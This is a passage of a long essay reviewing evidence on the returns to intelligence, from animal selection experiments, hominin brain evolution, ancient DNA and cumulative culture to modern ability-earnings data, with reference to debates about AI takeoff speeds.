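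The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the number task showed better learning in general. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their own interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later tests gave each side some support. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males learned a maze leading to a female faster than small-brained males did. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females learned when they had to keep relearning which of two options brought food. A larger brain seems to have helped with some problems but not others.

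Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied fruit flies bred for learning. In each generation, the flies chose between two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later, the researchers offered both flavours without quinine and kept only the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter left more descendants. Learning improved, but when food was short, larvae from the better-learning lines competed less well against other larvae. This disadvantage appeared even though the larvae did not need to learn anything, so it came from having the ability rather than from using it.

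The disadvantages of better learning differ between species. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of offspring. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it. *The quick are the dead* mentions that male worms bred for better learning survived less well but fathered more offspring.

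In that paper's own study, pheasants in the wild that were slow to unlearn an association lived longer than quick ones. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* cites a grasshopper experiment with the opposite pattern, in which better learners grew faster.

These experiments are better at showing that ability has costs than at showing whether its benefits outweighed them. The guppy study compared large-brained lines with small-brained ones. If ordinary guppies already had brains near the best size for their home streams, both lines would do worse there than ordinary guppies, and comparing the two lines would not reveal this. Laboratories also provide regular food and remove most dangers, so an animal there bears the costs of its brain but has few chances to benefit from it.

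### What models of brain growth imply about returns

Researchers have to simulate the experiment for human ancestors. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built an earlier version of the energy model from the previous section. Individuals in the model get energy by solving four kinds of problem: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, outwitting another individual, or joining a partner to outwit a rival pair. The researchers varied how often each kind came up and looked for the mixture that produced human-sized brains and bodies.

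The model's best match had 60% of problems solved alone, 30% with a partner, 10% in conflict between groups, and almost none in conflict between individuals. These shares come from fitting the model, not from observations of the past, and they depend on its other assumptions. When individuals in the model solve every problem alone, brains reach roughly Neanderthal size.

*Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) compares living primate species and finds that diet and other ecological factors consistently predict brain size, with some evidence that social life does too. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models a third possible explanation, that brains grew to store and use knowledge learned from others.

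González-Forero's 2024 version, in which brains grow because their development is tied to later fertility, makes it even harder to infer returns from brain size. When he removes the genetic link between brain size and the number of ovarian follicles, brains stop evolving. At the end of the simulation, an individual who gained extra skill with nothing else changing would still leave more offspring. But no change in how the body divides its energy would provide that skill with a net gain in offspring, so brain size stops changing. Someone who saw only that brains had stopped growing might wrongly conclude that extra skill was no longer useful.

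The outcome in the model also depends on the ancestral genes. Under the same conditions, one set led to human-sized brains and another led to the loss of the brain. Human-sized brains evolved only from ancestors whose genes could already produce large bodies. Two species could therefore face the same returns to thinking and end up with very different brains.

The model assumes no direct selection for brain size. It keeps the chance of surviving from one age to the next constant, so it leaves out any survival benefit from quick thinking, such as escaping a leopard. González-Forero notes that the model could include direct selection for cognitive ability, and an earlier study that assumed selection on brain and body size concluded that selection for larger brains drove the growth. His result shows that brains could have grown without such selection, which weakens the inference from brain size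 to the returns to cognitive ability.

### Did human brains shrink recently?

It is fairly clear that hominin brains grew until the last few thousand years. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that most of this growth happened gradually within species, and that it was faster in more recent species. This fits Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record, in which improvements did not become much harder to find.

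*Homo naledi*, an extinct human relative, had less than half our brain mass and lived at the same time as larger-brained relatives. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* argues that it behaved like them in some ways, but the evidence, which includes claims of deliberate burial, is heavily disputed. The species' survival does at least show that a hominin could still get by with a small brain.

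Anthropologists have suspected since at least the 1930s that human brains have shrunk. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average volume of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. The average today is about 1,350 millilitres, roughly 10% less. But the sample is small, and smaller bodies would explain part of the difference.

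According to Neuroscience News' *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size 3,000 Years Ago?*, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues tried to date the decline in 2021 by applying a statistical test for changes in trend to 985 fossil and modern skulls. They found that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others and so needed smaller brains, and they compared this with ant colonies, which solve problems collectively.

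Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and rejected the finding by DeSilva's team that human brains had shrunk. According to a UNLV statement presenting their side, more than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 covered the period of the supposed shrinkage. Complex societies also arose at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date for the shrinkage would be surprising. Villmoare and Grabowski found no change in brain size over the last 30,000 years. DeSilva's team replied with a revised dataset and again found a decline.

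Even if brains did shrink by 10%, that would be weak evidence about returns to intelligence. Among people today, brain size correlates only weakly with test scores, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Yudkowsky noted that smaller brains could also have been more efficient. And if DeSilva's explanation is right, the return to one person's brain fell because shared knowledge had become so useful.

### Ability and offspring in small-scale societies

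The most direct evidence would come from giving cognitive tests to a large group of foragers and later counting their surviving children. Very little evidence of this kind exists, because most cognitive tests were written for people who have been to school and foraging populations are small.

Hunting skill is the nearest substitute for intelligence with much data. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies and counted hunting ability as one kind of status, alongside strength, wealth and political influence. The average correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was 0.19, and it did not differ significantly between the kinds of status.

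A good hunter needs eyesight, stamina and courage as well as cognitive ability, so the correlation between cognitive ability and number of children is probably much lower than the 0.19 for hunting skill. If cognitive ability correlates at 0.3 with hunting skill, and men with more of it have more children only because they hunt better, its correlation with number of children would be 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.057. If the standard deviation of number of children is 70% of the average, a man one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability would have about 4% more children than average.

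Even an effect this small would add up over generations. If half of the variation in ability were genetic, average ability would rise by 0.02 SD per generation, or one SD in 50 generations (about 1,250 years). Researchers would need roughly 2,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, far more than most studies of foragers can recruit. A typical study could therefore find no link between ability and number of offspring even where selection for ability was strong.

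### Ancient DNA

Ancient DNA can reveal much weaker selection, because small effects accumulate over hundreds of generations. The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. It analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people.

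For each genetic variant, the researchers tested whether when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after allowing for how closely everyone in the sample was related. A variant would pass this test if it kept becoming more common at different times and places, but not if it became more common simply because migrants brought it.

They applied the same idea to polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many variants. Over ten thousand years, the average score rose by 0.74 SD for performance on intelligence tests, 1.12 SD for household income and 0.63 SD for years of schooling. Nearly all the increase came before about 2,000 years ago. An introduction to Patel's interview with Reich, *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, rounds the figure for cognitive performance up to a full SD and places most of the rise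 between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago.

The main technical worry is that such trends can be false. Populations differ genetically for reasons unrelated to a trait, and they may also differ in the trait for environmental reasons. A study that searches for variants linked to the trait can then wrongly attribute the environmental difference to genes. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* demonstrates this with a simulated trait that has no genetic basis but still produces apparent genetic differences between populations.

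Akbari and colleagues ran into the same problem with height. A simple analysis showed an overwhelmingly significant trend, which disappeared once they corrected for ancestry. The trend in the schooling score survived the correction, and it also appeared when they used effects estimated in East Asia, where differences between populations are unrelated to those in Europe. Estimates from comparisons within families, which avoid the problem, showed a trend in the same direction, but the evidence was weak because those studies are small. The rise in the scores is therefore probably real.

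It is much less certain what the rise meant for the people who lived through it. For most of the period, nobody took an intelligence test or went to school. The study could not determine whether selection favoured the cognitive part of the schooling score or the part that reflects other traits, such as persistence. Variants that raise the three scores also tend to lower body fat and the risk of diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have raised the scores as a side effect. The researchers found no sign of selection on the score for brain volume.

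Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, give a more general reason for caution, which is that a change in culture can hide, expose or even reverse a gene's effect on behaviour. A variant that helps a child sit through lessons today might have affected a Bronze Age herder quite differently. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) criticises writers who used an early version of the study to call hunter-gatherers less intelligent than farmers. It argues that the checks geneticists use against false trends also undermine genetic explanations of differences in average scores between racial groups.

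If the scores did track ability, we can estimate how much ability increased the number of surviving children. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, so the intelligence score rose by about 0.002 SD per generation. People one SD above average on the score must then have had about 0.2% more surviving children than average. The score is only weakly correlated with ability. If the correlation was 0.25, and selection acted on the score only through ability, people one SD above average in ability had about 0.7% more surviving children.

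That is less than the 0.86% advantage of a typical single variant among the several hundred that Akbari and colleagues identified with confidence. It is also far too small for anthropologists to detect, since they would need about 70,000 people, assuming the same spread in family size as before.

This estimate suggests that, at least in West Eurasia, selection may still have favoured slightly more ability until about 2,000 years ago. That would count against the sceptical claim that evolution had stopped raising human ability because more of it was no longer useful. But most of these people were farmers, so the figure may not hold for the foragers among whom human brains evolved. Hawks (2026), in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, takes the study as support for his team's earlier proposal that selection on humans accelerated in recent millennia. If it did, the conditions that raised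 the scores may have been new.

### Modern Iceland and Sweden

Selection on the schooling score has since reversed in at least one country. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores, especially women, had children later and had fewer of them. The average score fell by about 0.01 SD per decade. The effect remained after adjusting for how much schooling people had, so time spent in education cannot fully explain it.

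The ancient rise in the schooling score averaged 0.0006 SD per decade, so the Icelandic decline was about 16 times as fast. A decline at that rate would undo ten thousand years of gains in a little over 600 years. The two studies built their scores differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how quickly the reproductive return to a trait can change when people's lives change.

In Sweden, by contrast, men with higher measured ability had more children. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the intelligence tests that men took for military service to the number of children they later had. The researchers also compared brothers, which removes the influence of shared family background. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had only 0.09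 more.

Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. The Swedish study covered only men, while the Icelandic effect was stronger in women. A score for schooling also reflects traits other than ability, and people inclined towards long education may put off having children whatever their IQ.

Among Swedish men, the return to cognitive ability in number of children is strongly concave, with most of the difference at the bottom of the range. Kolk and Barclay found that the pattern was clearest in whether men had a first child. Men with very low scores may have trouble finding a partner or a steady job, and that problem would disappear well below exceptional ability. The flat top of the curve reflects family life in a country with reliable contraception, where a man who could have had ten children may have wanted only two.

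### What "low returns" would mean

The claim that ancestral returns to intelligence were low could mean that extra ability brought little net benefit, led to few extra offspring, or solved few extra problems. One of these can be true when the others are false. For example, a mutation might enlarge a forager's brain by 10% and let her solve 20% more of the problems she meets while looking for food. She might bring home 5% more food but share most of it, keeping an extra 1% for herself. If the larger brain uses up that 1%, she would have no more children than anyone else and the mutation would not spread, even though her band eats better and she is a much better problem-solver.

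At equilibrium, the net return to enlarging even a very useful organ is near zero, but it changes when the burden of supporting the organ changes. A 10% larger brain would need an extra 22 kilocalories a day, or about one watt, which is a real burden for a forager in a bad season but trivial for a machine.

The number of children people have depends on what they want and whom they compete with, as well as on what they can do. The estimates in this section range from about 4% more children per SD of ability, under generous assumptions about hunting, to 0.7% more, based on ancient DNA. Modern Icelanders with higher schooling scores have fewer children than average. All of these figures would be the same if an extra SD had let people solve twice as many problems but most of the benefit had gone to their neighbours.

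Problem solving is the outcome that matters most for forecasts about machines, but the ancestral evidence on it is the weakest. Researchers have measured it in guppies that learn mazes and in flies that avoid quinine, and selection in these animals produced clear gains on some tasks within a few generations. For human foragers, the closest measure is how much meat a hunter brings home, which also depends on his strength, his tools and what older hunters taught him.

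## How much of human success comes from shared knowledge

The human species, like a hunter taught by older hunters, depends on knowledge passed on by earlier generations. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming, cities and science all appeared within the last 12,000 years or so. Archaeologists have long debated why modern behaviour came so much later than modern anatomy, and Sterelny (2011) takes up this debate in *From hominins to humans*. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that do not learn from one another.

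Genetic change explains little of the later acceleration. Ancient DNA suggests that ability rose in West Eurasia, but if so, nearly all of the rise came long before steam engines, vaccines and computers. A LessWrong discussion, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, distinguishes between what people could learn and what they can do at their peak. Stone Age and modern people may be close on the first measure, but in a world full of tools they are far apart on the second.

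### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, attribute human success mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. They doubt that a newcomer marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, could work out alone all the techniques the Inuit there used. The Inuit made winter clothes from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. Their lamps burned seal fat through a wick of moss. They had no springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood and strengthened them with a web of sinew, which they lashed on rather than glued, probably because no glue would hold in the damp cold.

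Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that the Inuit have lived in that region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

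The comparison is an imperfect test of individual ability because the expeditions faced different conditions. Franklin had many more men to feed than Amundsen, on land that supported only small groups of Inuit. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning would also have weakened his men, who still had to learn to hunt.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). It could no longer hunt caribou, and it caught few of the plentiful char in its streams. People remembered the tools but could not recreate them, and their numbers fell. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools.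 The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew. They had ordinary human intelligence and a strong incentive to reinvent the tools, but had not managed to do so in the decades before the visitors came.

### Techniques that nobody understands

People can also use a technique without knowing why it works. Some of the sea creatures that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy, and local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat them. The women all follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Cooks in the Americas added chillies to meat long before anyone knew about microbes, and the chillies probably protected people from food poisoning.

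Children seem well suited to learning such techniques. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones and reach the reward more efficiently. Copying everything lets a child learn a technique even when nobody can identify its crucial step, though it looks less intelligent.

Copying would not raise a population's average fitness if it only saved effort. Suppose a technique is worth 10 units of food and working it out takes 4, so people who work it out gain 6. The first copiers gain the full 10, so they multiply. But as more people copy other copiers, more of them use techniques suited to an earlier climate or another valley. Copying spreads until its average benefit drops to 6, which is what everyone gained before copying began.

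Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying must also help people produce better techniques, which it does when each generation starts from the last one's designs. About half of all tiny random changes to a decent bow will improve it, but large changes rarely do, so a bowyer who inherits a good design can improve it through small changes. Someone who combines the bow shape used by the best bowyer with the sinew used by the best hunter may make a better bow than either of them, without inventing anything. This requires only enough intelligence to tell who is more successful. If most technology developed this way, one unusually clever forager would have added little to it.

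### Reasoning on the spot

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison and armour over many generations, but humans can think of a way round a defence within a lifetime, before the species can evolve a response. Prehistoric people probably drove large animals extinct in many of the places they entered, as this account would predict.

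Pinker gives the example of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, filled it with smoke and sealed the other exits. They dug several holes but missed the armadillo. One man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened above ground for the knot. He then laid the vine on the ground along the line of the burrow, and at their next attempt they dug straight down to the animal. Pinker thinks the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest.

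Pinker argues that language multiplies the value of reasoning because people can share know-how without losing it, as when someone who teaches a neighbour to fish can still fish. He therefore accepts that knowledge accumulates, but he thinks ordinary natural selection for reasoning, cooperation and language explains the human mind without giving cultural evolution a primary role.

Pinker also addresses a puzzle that troubled Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought foragers needed a brain only slightly better than an ape's but had one almost equal to a philosopher's. Pinker replies that people think about abstract subjects by reusing abilities that evolved for thinking about objects, places and forces. Science still doesn't come easily, and people without schooling have intuitions about motion that resemble medieval physics. If he is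 right, selection favoured a capacity for tracking and trapping that later proved useful for calculus, and we can infer little about its value to mathematicians from its value to foragers.

The two accounts differ mainly over how often somebody understands why a technique works. Reasoning and accident can both contribute to one invention. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to keep his kayak steady enough to fire a gun from it. He reasoned about the problem, but trailing a line behind the kayak failed, and a wooden plate modelled on a ship's rudder worked badly. Younger hunters copied the plate and, embarrassed by their crude versions, hid them below the waterline. The plates happened to work well enough there for hunters to use guns, and 50 years of small improvements followed.

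### Comparing toddlers with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans are generally more intelligent than apes or have special skills for learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans were generally more intelligent, the children should have outperformed the apes by similar amounts on physical and social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

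| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did twice as well on social ones. The largest gap was in solving a problem after watching someone else solve it, the skill that cumulative culture most obviously depends on.

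The children's and chimpanzees' scores on the physical tasks are less equal than they look. On a single-trial task that involved reaching a reward with a stick, children scored 23% and chimpanzees 74%. Without that task, the children's average for causality would be 80% and the chimpanzees' 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Guessing would also have narrowed the gap in physical scores, because it could succeed on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

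The age difference also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children's brains still had years of growth ahead, and the children had already been talking for about a year. The experiment shows that social learning develops early in humans, but it cannot show how much of adults' superiority at physical problems comes from culture and how much from brain maturation.

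### A threshold for accumulating knowledge

According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, most of the abilities that researchers once thought unique to human culture also exist in other species to a lesser degree. A difference of degree can still have large effects, because a skill survives only if people pass it on at least as fast as they lose it. Suppose each skilled person teaches an average of 1.1 pupils. If 90% of pupils learn the skill properly, each teacher leaves an average of 0.99 successors and the skill slowly dies out. If 95% do, each leaves 1.045 and the skill spreads.

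In the post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that raising the accuracy of copying from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, so a chain of teachers and pupils lasts about twice as long before it breaks. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Each skill might then cross its threshold suddenly while the total number of skills grew gradually.

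Yudkowsky considers, through a series of claims and replies, whether crossing such a threshold was a one-time gain. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but this enormous difference may overstate the return to better brains, because humans are also far more numerous and much better at communicating, including through writing.

Someone who believes returns are high can reply that shared knowledge is useless to those who cannot understand it. Even if a device copied skills from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that a species learns to accumulate knowledge only once. Humans can already do this, so a more able mind might not surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

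But humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. In Yudkowsky's terms, we might be 1% of the way past it rather than 99%. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, and nobody can make a thousand copies of Einstein that read one another's thoughts.

The sceptic answers that accumulating the first 1% of knowledge may bring most of the benefit. Suppose that output equals the number of minds multiplied by the share of their knowledge that accumulates. A thousand minds at 1% produce 10 units, while 100 million minds at zero produce nothing. But if the 100 million also reach 1%, they produce a million units, and the thousand minds would produce only 1,000 even if they shared everything. In this model, a small group can outproduce a huge population only while that population accumulates almost nothing.

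Yudkowsky doubts that real thresholds are so tidy, and he cites the printing press. It seems to have brought larger gains than either speech or writing, though it should have added little if they had already captured most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. This is good evidence that sharing had not reached its limit, but weaker evidence about the return to individual ability, since readers of printed books had much the same brains as readers of manuscripts. A machine that shared knowledge better than people do would gain in the same way, even if it were no cleverer.

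General reasoning is another possible one-time gain. Humans can grasp concepts, such as the number 37, that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think any possible thought, so no superintelligence ever appears. The idea resembles a principle of computer science, that one simple machine can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this unconvincing, because someone who cannot learn linear algebra could in principle simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra.

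He accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds but does not believe that such a young species has crossed them all, since humans still cannot move onto larger hardware or rewrite their own minds. He concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains, so his view rests mainly on how many further improvements he can imagine.

### Societies and individuals

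Katja Grace of AI Impacts applies the cultural account to machines in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens human survival. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries, and from banks, messaging systems and other ways of coordinating large numbers of people.

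Grace infers that a machine twice as clever as any human would not have technology twice as good. It could buy a larger share of what society already produces, but its own contribution to technology would still be tiny. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Grace says that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons alone is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

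Grace's comparison shows an enormous return to living in a knowledgeable society, but it is weaker evidence about the return to ability within one. She observes that geniuses today live much like everyone else, but their own living standards don't include whatever their discoveries add to other people's lives, such as the benefits of Trevithick's steam engine.

The factor of 100,000 also applies only to a single machine of roughly human ability. If one system could do the work of a thousand people, and the work could be divided up, a hundred copies would match the whole project. Grace accepts that many AI systems together could make great progress, and guesses they will be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity has written down. But AI systems may miss knowledge that people acquire through habits and customs, and people may deny them the jobs and legal rights that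 let humans use their society's resources.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI need not improve abruptly just because the human advantage over chimpanzees appeared within a few million years. Chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, which has little to do with making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There might therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at these things but were never selected. Once human ancestors lived in a way that rewarded such changes, progress could be very fast. Engineers, by contrast, select AI systems for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and usefulness to rise more smoothly.

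Christiano's argument is about how suddenly an advantage appears. It doesn't imply that the advantage will be small, and he expects even AI somewhat weaker than the most powerful kind to transform the world.

*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* proposes that a chimpanzee-like mind would need only small adjustments to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention to begin relying more on a rich cultural environment. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. He attributes the abruptness of human progress to features of evolution like this one, and thinks they make evolution a bad analogy for training AI.

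*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, suggests that human ancestors may already have been passing on as much as was worthwhile before something else, perhaps culture becoming able to sustain itself, made learning from others more valuable. On this account, chimpanzees lack culture like ours because it would do them little good, so there was no easy improvement for evolution to make.

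Ngo is similarly unsure. He gives a very rough estimate of 40% that other species lack such culture mainly because it becomes useful only alongside other skills. He puts 45% on there having been too little selection for it, partly because language benefits an individual only if others use it too, and 15% on cultural skills being too complex to evolve quickly. He also thinks AI developers may overlook simple, powerful improvements for long periods, so progress could still come in jumps.

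### Ability and the stock of knowledge

On either account of human success, the return to ability depends on the knowledge available. Suppose an extra unit of ability lets someone solve 1% more of the problems that existing knowledge puts within reach. A forager with 200 such problems would solve two more, while someone with the same brain and the same improvement in a society with a million such problems would solve 10,000 more.

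More knowledge can also make ability less valuable. A cook who follows a recipe with chillies gets the same protection as the person who first thought of it, however clever the cook is. Shared knowledge therefore probably lowers the return to ability in tasks that others have already solved, and raises it where people combine or extend what is known. Von Neumann, for example, could not have contributed to quantum mechanics 20,000 years ago, because the knowledge he built on did not yet exist.

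Low returns among foragers would therefore not show that returns are low now. A slightly larger brain may not have been worth the extra food to someone with a few dozen tools, but the same increase in ability could be worth far more to someone with a laboratory and a library. Natural selection never acted on brain size under those conditions.

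## Earnings and other life outcomes across the range of ability

Evidence on the benefits of ability is much better for modern societies than for foragers, because researchers in several countries have tested children and young adults and recorded their earnings, health and savings decades later. Most of these outcomes improve fairly steadily with ability across the range the tests cover. The results differ mainly among the highest earners, whose average ability stops rising with pay in Sweden but rises faster than at any lower pay level in Finland and Norway.

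### The search for a threshold

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the popular idea that more ability stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 100 or 120. They used data on 48,558 people from four long-running studies: two American surveys of young people that began in 1979 and 1997, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, and the 1970 British Cohort Study. They checked whether a straight line or a curve better described the relation between ability in youth and later outcomes in education, work, health and social life.

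Brown and colleagues found that most outcomes either improved roughly in a straight line with ability or hardly changed. On average, ability explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, depending on the outcome, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only a further 0.1%. They found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping, and no disadvantage to higher ability.

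The 0.1% average is strong evidence against a threshold near an IQ of 100, weaker evidence against one at 120, and almost no evidence against one at 130. Suppose ability explains 10% of the variation in an outcome but makes no difference above the threshold. A straight line then leaves 2.7 of those 10 percentage points unexplained if the threshold is at 100, 0.3 if it is at 120, and only about 0.05 if it is at 130, because so few people score above 130.

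A bend in the curve can also matter in practice while explaining almost none of the variation. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) compares test scores at age 10 with household finances at 46 in the British cohort. Its curve predicts savings of about £30,000 for people with an average score, £47,000 for those one SD higher and £72,000 for those two SDs higher. The predicted increase is 42% larger for the second SD than for the first, but the bend explains only about 0.2% of the variation.

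When Gladstone and Barrett adjusted for family background and adult income, the bend shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. But missing answers had cut the sample from 5,341 to 3,894, which made any bend harder to detect. Adjusting for income may also remove part of ability's effect, since clever people may save more because they earn more.

Other financial outcomes vary with ability in different ways. The chance of carrying credit or store card debt was about 24% for people who scored two SDs below average, 41% for average scorers and 34% for those two SDs above. Low scorers may have trouble getting credit and high scorers may not need it, so less debt is not always a sign of better financial decisions.

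### The dispute over top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,387 Swedish men with their scores on the military's compulsory entrance test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability also levelled off in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. Keuschnigg's employer, Linköping University (2023), reported that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

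According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills.

The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland. In his preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the Finnish curve closely matches the Swedish one for the lower 90% of earners, then gets steeper. A fuller study, *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found the same pattern in both. Men in the top 1% of earners scored about one SD higher than median earners, and almost none of them had very low scores.

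The table compares the Swedish study with Terviö's draft.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men with full records | 59,387 | about 336,000 |
| Share of men who took the test | about 94% | 80% |
| Time of test | before service, at 18–19 | first weeks of service |
| Number of subtests | four | three |
| Pay | wages, over 11 years around age 40 | wages and business income, ages 35–45 |
| Average ability in the top tenth of earners | flat, then slightly lower | rises ever more steeply |

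Sample size does not explain the difference. The Swedish top 1% contains only about 590 men, but the standard error of their average score is about 0.04 SD, too small to hide a steep rise. The Swedish researchers also selected their men strictly. They started with 670,203 people who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, according to the passage quoted in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (washparkprophet, 2023). They kept only Swedish-born men with a compulsory test score and 11 years of earnings. But when Terviö required 11 years of earnings in Finland, the shape of the curve hardly changed.

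All three countries report ability on a nine-point scale, in which each point between the extremes covers half an SD. The Norwegian version combines timed tests of arithmetic, word similarities and figures, as *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* describes. In Finland, scoring gradually became more generous until the military apparently revised it in 1996, and the average dropped from 5.87 to 5.17 in a year. Terviö's main analysis excludes men born late enough to be affected by this. He also found the same curve with a more detailed score, which weights the subtests by how well they predict earnings.

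The Finnish wage data are top-coded, meaning that each year the statistics office replaces every wage in the top 1% with the median for that group. This affects almost 90% of the annual wages of men in the top 1% of long-run earners. Top-coding blurs differences among the best paid, which should make the Finnish curve look flatter at the top, so it cannot have created the steepness. But it also means we can't tell from these data whether ability levels off among the top 0.1% of earners.

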